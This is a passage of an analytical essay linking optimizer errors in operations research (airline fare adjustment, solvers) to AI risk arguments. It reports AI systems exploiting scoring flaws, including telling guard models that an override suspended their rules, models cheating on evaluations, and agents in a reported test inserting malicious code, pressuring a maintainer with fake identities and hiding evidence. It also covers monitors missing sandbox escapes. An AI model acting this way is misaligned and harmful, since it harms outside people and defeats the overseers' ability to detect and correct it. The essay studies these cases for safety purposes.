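Adding the $500 ticket to the other two raises the chance of a sale by 20 percentage points but raises revenue by only $40 per customer, or $200 per extra ticket sold, because some business travelers switch to it from the $800 ticket. The airline should therefore offer it only when a seat is otherwise worth less than $200. The $450 ticket brings in $450 per extra sale because business travelers can't use it, so the airline should offer it before the $500 one.

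Fiig and colleagues use the same idea to repair existing systems without replacing them. Their method, called fare adjustment, gives the old software the extra revenue from opening each fare instead of its price. They illustrate it with a flight that has 100 seats and no restrictions on any ticket, so everyone buys the lowest fare on sale:

| Lowest fare on sale | Customers | Revenue before the seat limit | Adjusted fare |
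|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 31.2 | $37,486 | $1,200 |
| $1,000 | 42.1 | $42,167 | $428 |
| $800 | 56.9 | $45,536 | $228 |
| $600 | 76.8 | $46,100 | $28 |
| $400 | 103.7 | $41,486 | −$172 |
| $200 | 140.0 | $28,000 | −$372 |

Opening the $1,000 fare attracts 10.9 new customers, who pay about $10,900. But the 31.2 people who would have paid $1,200 now pay $200 less, which costs the airline about $6,240. The airline therefore gains about $4,660, or $428 per new customer. By the same calculation, opening the $400 fare loses money, so the airline should leave about 23 seats empty instead. A system that assumes each fare has its own customers would open the $400 fare to fill those seats.

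These adjustments require forecasts of how much people are willing to pay, which past bookings don't show. Someone who bought a $600 ticket might have been willing to pay $1,000. A hybrid forecast separates customers who chose a ticket for its conditions from those who bought whatever was cheapest, then estimates how many of the second group would pay more if the airline closed the lower fares.

Fiig and colleagues tested both repairs, hybrid forecasting and fare adjustment, in a simulator whose passengers choose among airlines and fares. The airlines' systems receive only booking data, as they would in reality. Hybrid forecasting alone raised revenue by roughly 10 to 16 percent, and fare adjustment added another 9 to 16 percent. With two airlines and no ticket restrictions, the airline that adopted both earned 20 percent more, although it filled only 68 percent of its seats, down from 85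 percent. Its competitor gained 14 percent by carrying the low-fare passengers that the first airline turned away.

These gains are so large partly because they were measured against a traditional system that was already spiraling down. Evidence from actual flights is much weaker. PROS's *Hybrid Forecasting for Revenue Management in Action*, a case study from a company that sells this software, reports a 4.7 percent increase in revenue in three test markets at an airline in the Middle East. Eijken added a probability that customers will buy the high fare when the low one is closed, which weakened the spiral but did not eliminate it.

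### Deliberate experiments

An airline that always uses the prices its model recommends learns little about what would happen at other prices. It can learn more by making small deliberate changes. Suppose the airline with 100 seats has reached a protection level of 40. If it protected 70 seats on half of its flights, chosen at random, average revenue on those flights would be 91 instead of 82. The airline could then see that it should protect more seats, even if it knew nothing about flexible customers.

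Reuters Events' *Balancing ‘learning’ and ‘earning’ in airline pricing* suggests randomly adding $10 or $20 to fares during test periods more than 45 days before departure. If bookings continue at the same rate, the higher fare becomes the new default. *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management* (2022) builds experiments into the objective by rewarding prices for improving the demand estimate as well as for earning more now. Over long periods, this approach earned more than methods that only maximize revenue. The researchers assumed that the airline never runs out of seats, so the result doesn't cover the censoring that caused the collapse from 100 to 0.

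With the right experiments, a seller may not need a correct model. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, study a seller who fits a straight line to a curved demand function. If the seller keeps testing prices close to the current one, the line can be accurate enough in that range to show whether to raise or lower the price, much like a surrogate inside a trust region. The seller then fits a new line at the new price. This works because the seller compares prices again before fitting each line, whereas the airline in the spiral never compares different protection levels.

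Experiments are harder for organizations that set a policy once and don't change it. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) studies retailers who choose their stock levels from historical sales and then keep them fairly stable. Sales can't exceed stock, so a retailer's past stock levels limit how much demand it can observe. If a bakery has always made 20 loaves a day and usually sells out, it can't learn from ten more years of the same records whether to make 25 or 40. It would learn much more by baking 40 for a few weeks, though some bread would go unsold.

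## Whether the record in operations research supports skepticism about AI

In the cases so far, optimizers exploited errors all the time, but the damage was usually a wasted computer run, a rejected design or some lost revenue. A skeptic about AI risk could build an argument on this record:

1. Optimizers routinely exploit errors in their models.
2. People usually notice the bad solutions and correct the models.
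3. The harm has therefore been limited.
4. Developers will build AI systems through similar cycles of testing and correction.
5. So the tendency of AI systems to exploit loopholes is an engineering problem that people can manage.

This argument is a reconstruction. The people who come closest to making it argue from engineering or technology in general. One is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who debated Stuart Russell in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat…* (2020). Pinker said that stories of AI disasters assume designers foolish enough to give a system control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first. He argued that real engineers would "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything.

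The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". According to the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they reason that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects will arrive gradually. The reply objects that the effects may be gradual only at first.

The record strongly supports the claim that optimizers exploit errors, but there is less evidence that people usually notice. Energy modelers knew that storage in their models wasted electricity but seem to have published nothing about it for years, and a small typing error in a crop yield might never be noticed. It is also hard to tell why the harm has been limited. Low stakes may be part of the reason, since a bad plan for a printer factory can do only limited damage even if nobody reviews it.

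### What a solver lacks

People may also have caught errors partly because solvers are limited. A solver has no access to the world, so it can only propose plans. It also keeps no record of corrections. When Dantzig removed vinegar from his list of foods, the solver had no information about why he had removed it or what he might remove next.

A solver also has no model of its reviewer, and this may matter most. It returns minus 5 printers as readily as 15 because the production manager's opinion is not part of the objective, and the absurd number reveals the error. An optimizer that scored plans by whether the manager would approve them would avoid minus 5 printers, but its scoring would not penalize errors that the manager tends to overlook.

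Suppose a manager reviews a solver's plans and approves 1 in 100 of the flawed ones by mistake. If the solver chooses plans without using any information about the manager's judgment, about 1 percent of its flawed plans will be approved. But if it can test 100 unrelated flawed plans against an accurate model of that judgment, it has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that the manager will approve. The review then fails for the same reason as judging a policy with the data used to choose it, because the plan was selected for passing the test that is supposed to check it.

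John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar argument in the 2022 post *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers may fix some bugs, but they also stop the software from reporting errors. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system to behave in ways people rate highly, has the same effect. It removes the problems people notice and favors the ones they overlook. This can happen even if the system is not very capable and does not intend to deceive anyone.

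Wentworth also describes problems that testing would not reveal in time. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became clear only after decades of widespread use. In another example, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and shares the plans online, without thinking to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Similarly, nobody mentioned the tray machine to the modeler, but the factory would discover that mistake on the first day.

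Wentworth mostly writes as if trial and error either works or fails. Many problems are probably somewhere in between, and researchers can sometimes restate a hard problem in a form they can test safely on a small scale.

### Access and autonomy as design choices

Skeptics can reply that people decide how much access an AI system has. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier imagines cheap 3-D printed drones that kill people. He argues that it matters little whether terrorists or an AI program sends them out. In his view, the danger comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, so society needs to control the actuator. A company could follow this advice by letting an AI system propose plans but not carry them out. Pinker likewise prefers tools that solve specific problems to a system that can pursue broad goals by any means.

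Developers can also deploy a system in stages. They might first let it only propose actions, then let it take small actions that are easy to undo, and allow larger ones if those go well. This resembles a trust region, which grows only when the surrogate's predictions prove accurate.

However, companies have strong incentives to give AI systems more freedom. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines the case for worry before criticizing it. That case starts with the claim that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, partly because goal-directed behavior is economically valuable. A company that makes its AI system wait for approval before every action also loses much of the time the system could save.

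Review can become a formality too. In the Swiss refugee trial, placement officers almost always followed the recommendations, although half of them were random.

Russell doubted that testing could give much confidence. Intel had tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a bug that made some results wrong. Testing an AI system is harder, because the result depends on how the system and the world affect each other. Staged deployment helps only if problems that would occur later can be detected in the early stages. According to Arbital, a patch may work on a weak system and fail on a stronger one.

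Russell also described an exchange with Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook. LeCun had said that only a very foolish person would give a powerful system the wrong objective and deploy it all over the world. Russell suggested click-through, the rate at which people click on what a system shows them, as an example. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped using it years earlier because it was the wrong objective. Each side can use this story, since Facebook deployed a wrong objective to a huge number of people but also found the mistake and replaced the objective.

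### Norms that nobody writes down

Another reply is that AI systems learn many things that a modeler has to write into a linear program. The printer formulation needs a constraint that rules out negative production. A language model trained on human writing has learned that a factory can't make minus 5 printers and that nobody wants to drink 500 gallons of vinegar. This difference is important if missing constraints are the most common error in optimization models.

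Developers can also keep a system close to what it learned from people. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that developers often penalize a language model for moving too far from its original behavior during later training. This is similar to requiring new laser pulses to resemble ones that already work.

An AI system can answer questions about a norm correctly even if its objective omits that norm. It might correctly answer that vinegar is undrinkable and still get a higher score by recommending it. If developers fit the objective to human ratings, the objective is also a kind of surrogate model, and a search may find where it is wrong.

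Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people, from "consequentialist" objectives, which score only outcomes. Imitation passes on many human norms but helps little with tasks people don't know how to do. A developer who wants a cure for cancer can reward the outcome without knowing how to reach it, but that reward does not favor familiar methods over strange ones.

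### What happens to whatever the objective omits

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, considers a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which can be very harmful if people care about one of those variables.

In the debate, Pinker objected that even simple machines have more than one goal, since a car has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell replied that any number of goals amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and that the ranking will always leave something out. People don't list the color of the sky among human values, for instance, because nobody is thinking of changing it, but many would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes.

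An omitted variable goes to an extreme when changing it frees up resources for something the objective includes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, also points out that Russell's claim is less obvious if the variables in the objective only have to reach plausible values. But as the post's title suggests, a system with a modest target may still go to extremes to make sure of hitting it.

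*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves when an incomplete objective leads to disaster. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. A robot, which can stand for any AI system, has an objective that covers only some of these attributes, and it eventually maximizes that objective.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The person cares about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (E), the diversity of content (D) and the well-being of the community (W):

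```
true value  =  A + E + D + W
subject to  A² + E² + D² + W² ≤ 100
```

Suppose the robot's objective is A + E, because the other two are hard to measure, and that diversity and well-being are high at the start:

| | A | E | D | W | Robot's objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

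At first the robot does some good, because ad revenue and engagement start out low. After the halfway point, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain in revenue and engagement.

The loss stops at 14.1 because the constraint uses squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for any level of true value, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Second, some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the robot eventually pushes the true value below any given level, for every incomplete objective in the model.

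Compactness excludes cases like the one where the true value is x + y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 10. An extreme state such as x = 1,010 and y = −1,000 is harmless here, because the person will always trade x for y at the same rate and so finds it as good as any other. Extreme results become harmful if, for example, each additional unit of an attribute is worth less than the last relative to the resources it uses.

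The theorem describes where the robot ends up but not how long it takes to get there, and a robot that stops partway can do a lot of good. In many operations research models, the omitted attributes also can't fall very far, which may be another reason the record is mild.

### When updating the objective works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person inspect the world at regular intervals and either switch the robot off or give it a new objective. This alone isn't enough, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in ad revenue before the first inspection. The only safe choice is therefore to switch it off immediately.

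They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it needs to for gains in its objective. The person calculates each attribute's sensitivity:

```
sensitivity  =  gain in true value from a little more of the attribute
                / resources that the increase uses
```

In the example, this sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. At the start it is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The person should put the most sensitive attributes into the objective. The robot then raises the true value when it moves resources to them from less sensitive attributes, as long as the move is small enough. The gain grows in proportion to the size of the move, while the error from treating the sensitivities as fixed grows with the square of that size.

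When all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and the person should stop the robot. In this example, that is also the best possible state. In general, the method guarantees improvement but may not reach the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can reach it if the robot also holds the omitted attributes constant and each new objective includes the most and least sensitive attributes.

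In the model, updating the robot's objective works if the robot is efficient, doesn't change the world too much between inspections and doesn't interfere with the updates. The person also has to see the state of every attribute and know how much each one matters. No loss in the model is permanent, so a new objective can restore diversity even after it falls to zero.

A solver easily meets the conditions about speed and interference, since it changes nothing in the world between runs and can't prevent anyone from editing the formulation. Modelers had more trouble meeting the condition about knowledge. For example, nobody told them about the tray machine. The airline in the spiral updated its forecasts after every flight, but its sales records didn't show what it was losing. An AI system that acts quickly or can influence its overseers could fail to meet all of these conditions.

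### From exploited errors to catastrophe

The record therefore gives skeptics no reason to doubt that AI systems will exploit errors. Solvers do so because they maximize, and a more thorough search generally finds more errors. Whether such exploitation becomes catastrophic is a separate question.

Marklund and colleagues agree with the skeptics that most cases in which AI systems have exploited flaws in their objectives were benign, and that developers can typically patch a particular flaw once they find it. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed consequentialist objective will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want.

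They argue that the danger comes from competence. A robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world. Their more realistic example is an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes the tests. A linear programming solver could exploit an error in a simulator, but it couldn't rewrite the simulator.

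In the simplest version of the proof, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, a the chance that a capable system can bring about any given outcome, and v the required chance of a safe result. The objective must then contain at least this many bits of information about the person's preferences:

```
(1/a) × [ v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s)) ]
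```

The part in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The system can't reach most outcomes, so the objective has to identify about 1/a safe ones for there to be, on average, one that the system can reach.

If one outcome in a billion is safe, one in a million is attainable and the required chance is 50 percent, the formula gives about 14 million bits, or less than two megabytes, which would be no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitively large number because they treat an outcome as the entire history of what the system will observe. They suggest that specifying one history might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of them.

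This version also assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. Another version lets groups of similar outcomes share the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be huge, but their argument assumes that outcomes within a group are about equally attainable. A skeptic who thinks AI systems can learn general human norms from examples has good reason to question these assumptions.

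The paper also proves that a system can do better than an uninformed policy, even with very little information about people's preferences, if developers limit how hard it optimizes. It leaves open whether continually updating the objective would prevent catastrophe. It is also unclear whether the result applies to trained systems, since these don't explicitly optimize an objective when people use them.

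Wentworth considers the objection that organizations constantly reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. He answers that wiping out humanity is hard with only twentieth-century capabilities. If he is right, past harm was limited by what people and machines could do, and the good record is little evidence of how safe more capable systems will be.

Russell did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or strongly restrict further development. This forecast, like the skeptical argument, depends on people noticing problems in time. Russell disagreed with Pinker largely about how to make that happen, since he thought people could prevent failures only if they discussed them in advance.

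## What happens when the optimizer can act

Unlike solvers, AI systems built on language models vary widely in what they can do. Some only write programs that another program scores, while others can use a computer connected to the internet. If operations research has a good record because people reviewed plans before anyone carried them out, exploited errors should be more dangerous in systems with more access.

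### AlphaEvolve and its scoring programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects by evolving computer programs. A language model makes altered copies of the best programs. A scoring program, usually written by the user, runs and scores each copy, and the best copies go into the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

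The researchers also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. One case involved Paul Erdős's question of whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices equally far from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equally far from it. To allow for rounding, the scoring program at first counted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve then put many of the vertices in almost the same place, so the program counted the distances to them as equal.

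To prevent this, the researchers scaled every polygon to the same width and divided its error by the square of its shortest side. This multiplies the error by 100 if the shortest side is 0.1 and by a million if it is 0.001, so crowding the vertices together no longer helped. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three other vertices at the same distance from it, but none in which every vertex has four.

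Another problem is to find the largest flat shape that can move around a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the scoring program computed the largest shape that could follow it. If such a program checks only certain positions along the path, it can accept a shape that would hit a wall at a position it didn't check. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the shape that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve still came within 0.02 percent of the best possible area. In a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier candidate.

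Both repairs deal with a whole class of errors, as Sigmund's filter did for checkerboards. They are possible because success in mathematics has an exact definition, so the researchers could make the scoring program conservative.

A score can also be accurate but incomplete. One problem is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a square grid while leaving one cell uncovered in each row and column. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works on grids of every size, but scored its programs only on perfect-square sizes. It found programs that were optimal for those sizes, but when the researchers tested one on other sizes, the results were inconsistent. Drela's airfoils likewise performed well only at the lift coefficients he had included.

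### Scores that depend on another language model

Exact scoring is harder when a language model is part of the test. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function by questioning a second language model, which had been given the function and told never to reveal all of it. The search found ways of asking that sometimes made the model reveal it anyway, and the best programs just extracted the answer faster. The researchers then limited the model's replies to "yes" or "no" and counted anything else as "yes". This worked better, but the second model had to be cheap and often gave wrong answers.

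In a logic puzzle, three doors hid $0, $100 and $110. AlphaEvolve searched for programs that could ask two questions of guards, played by cheap language models, who lied or told the truth according to fixed rules. It found a perfect strategy within minutes, but the strategy earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood its complicated questions. Rewording them raised the average to $94. Later programs manipulated the guards, and the final one earned the full $110 by telling them that an override had suspended their rules.

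The problem was not visible in the score, since the honest strategy would also earn $110 with competent guards. The researchers could tell the difference because they read the questions. They could take their time because nothing in the puzzle affected anyone outside the experiment.

### Agents that cheat on tests

A coding agent is a language model that can write code, run it and revise it. Developers often judge the result with automated tests, which can also have loopholes. Suppose an agent is asked to write a program that solves the printer factory's problem, and the test checks only that the answer is $5,050. A program that just prints "5,050" will pass without solving the problem.

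The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured a broader kind of cheating in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within stated rules. A second language model read the full record of each run and flagged actions that broke the rules. AISI checked this monitor against cheating that people had identified, but the monitor still misses some, so the measured rates are lower bounds.

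Every model tried to cheat in some of its runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems other than the target or probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently try to cheat more or less often than weaker ones. AISI takes this as a sign that the details of training matter a great deal.

An answer obtained by cheating looks exactly like a legitimate one, so AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results about what models can do. To the best of its knowledge, no published result includes a successful cheat. Asking the models was much less reliable. They described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

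A setup error had made another model's task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded if the systems had been less secure.

Closing one loophole in a test may not undo what a model has already learned from exploiting it. A linear programming solver doesn't have this problem, because it keeps nothing from one run to the next. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper from Anthropic on reward hacking, or getting a high score in training in a way the developers did not intend. An experimental model trained on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The result shows that such effects are possible,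 but not how common they are in released models.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks for testing hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the test and took action against real people or organizations:

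| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that they acted this way to complete the task.

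In the most serious case, a person reviewed the code before it could take effect. The maintainer refused it, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but these reviewers were outsiders who had not agreed to take part in the test. The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it only on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped all runs within about an hour. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

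Part of the cause was an ordinary formulation error in the instructions, which in some runs led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. In other runs, an agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. This fits Arbital's warning about patches.

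### Incidents that came to light late

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The people running the tests therefore had a wrong model of what the system could reach.

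Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August while collecting material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. It had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

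Anthropic then screened roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The result is reassuring, though a Claude model may overlook some of the same things as the Claude models it is checking.

Anthropic argues that the misconduct in these four cases was limited because the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence or tried to coordinate with other agents. The company considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In AISI's test, however, an agent did try to hide evidence of what it had done.

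### Replays of the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation to study whether Mythos 5 treated the people it targeted as real. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

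Anthropic got a related result when it altered a transcript from one of its own incidents to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive action.

AISI (2026) reported in its October follow-up that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs more often mentioned being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

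The replays alone can't settle this. Suppose a model attacks in 20 percent of the runs it takes to be real and in none of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes nine out of ten replays, it will attack in 2 percent of them. A better-trained model that attacks in 2 percent of all situations would produce the same figure, but it would attack only a tenth as often in real use. Mythos 5's attacks also show that a model doesn't always behave better when it believes a situation is artificial.

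### Review before the action

After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI restricted internet access, began monitoring runs as they happen and changed how it designs tests. By October 1, it was able to resume most of its testing.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar change, a classifier that checks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. This puts the agent in roughly the position of a solver, except that a program does the first review.

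Anthropic also checked its recent internal tests. In those that used its sandbox tooling, which isolates a model from other systems, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. It did find that models had exploited several setup mistakes, but without compromising anything outside the sandbox. People were still making the kind of mistake that caused the earlier incidents, but the barriers limited the consequences. A few months is too short to tell how well the new safeguards will work. They are also easier to apply in a test than in a business that wants an agent to send messages or change software.

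### Monitors that catch less

A program that reviews actions is useful only if it can recognize the bad ones. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

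One of these properties is that models usually have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which a monitor can then read. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use.

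In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a prerelease version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64 percent of its runs across all sandboxes. If it refused equally often in each one, about 16 percent of all its runs in the weakest sandbox ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

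The number of undetected escapes depends on how often a model tries to escape and how often the monitor misses an attempt. A later model that tried half as often but slipped past the monitor twice as often per attempt would escape undetected just as many times. AISI's cheating tests found no clear link between capability and the rate of attempts, so better training might well reduce that rate, but the monitor's miss rate has been rising. The lack of harm in July is therefore weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do, since such an agent might write malicious code that a careful maintainer would approve.
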